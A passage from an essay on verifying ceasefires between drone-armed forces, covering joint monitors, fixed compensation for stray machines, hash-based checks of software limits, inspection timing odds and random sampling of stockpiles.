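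Joint monitors work more slowly. Korea's armistice created a commission with officers from both sides and joint observer teams to investigate violations. In eastern Ukraine, international monitors recorded about 400,000 ceasefire violations in 2017 alone, but their reports generally did not assign blame, and jamming often interfered with their drones. For automated forces, monitors would be more effective if every machine kept a tamper-proof record of its last contact and launch time. Monitors could recover this record from a machine's wreckage, although they would still have to rule out that someone had captured and relaunched it. Their findings would come too late to affect the first exchange of fire, but they could discourage a government from repeatedly blaming its attacks on stray machines.

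Compensation takes even longer. The United States shot down the Iranian airliner in 1988 and agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million in 1996. A ceasefire could fix the amounts in advance and make the owner of a stray pay without admitting guilt, much as the Treaty of Ghent required governments to return ships regardless of what the captains who took them knew. Governments could then offer their public something other than retaliation, and armies would have a reason to keep strays rare. A rich country might treat the payments as the price of a few useful attacks, so they should rise steeply with each stray.

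If negotiators can agree on only one of these measures, it should probably be the delay, because the others depend on people having time to think. But without a hotline, the southern commander would still be guessing at 12:17, even with a delay.

### Checking limits that software can lift in minutes

An army can use a software setting to stop its drones from attacking, and can reverse the setting just as easily. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, called the April 2026 ceasefire "a pause", and Hegseth said that US forces were ready "to restart at a moment's notice". Because software limits are quick to lift, a government that wants to keep the option of restarting will prefer them to locking its drones in warehouses, but its opponent will not find such limits very reassuring.

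Inspectors could check a program without reading it by using a hash, a short number calculated from the whole program. Almost any change to the program produces a different number. Both sides could record the hash of an approved version, and inspectors could later have a drone recalculate it. This keeps the targeting code secret, but a drone could be programmed to report the old number while running new software, so inspectors would need to be able to trust the chip that does the calculation. The approved version could also contain a hidden condition that lifts the ban.

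The larger problem is timing, because a software limit on its own gives the other side almost no warning when an army lifts it. Suppose inspectors check every hour, and the army starts lifting the limit at a random moment and needs five minutes to finish. The chance that a check falls within those five minutes is 5/60, or about 8 percent. Most of the time, the next check would come after the drones were ready, and perhaps after they had taken off. If the army also had to fetch fuzes and batteries from separate depots and fit them, which might take six hours, six checks would fall within that time, and the other side would have hours of warning.

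Software limits are still worth having because they help a government that intends to keep a truce prevent accidents, such as an attack by a forgotten drone. They do much less to restrain a government that intends to cheat.

Air-defense guns cannot be put in storage because they have to stay active in case the truce fails, so inspectors would need to confirm that they cannot attack targets on the ground. Checking every stored drone would take a long time, but inspectors could check a random sample instead. If 1 percent of a large stockpile were secretly armed, a sample of 299 drones, the same number as in tests of a stop order, would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one armed drone.

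Inspectors can only sample containers that the owner has declared. Inspectors at declared depots would have had little chance of finding the drones that Ukraine hid in trucks for its June 2025 attack.
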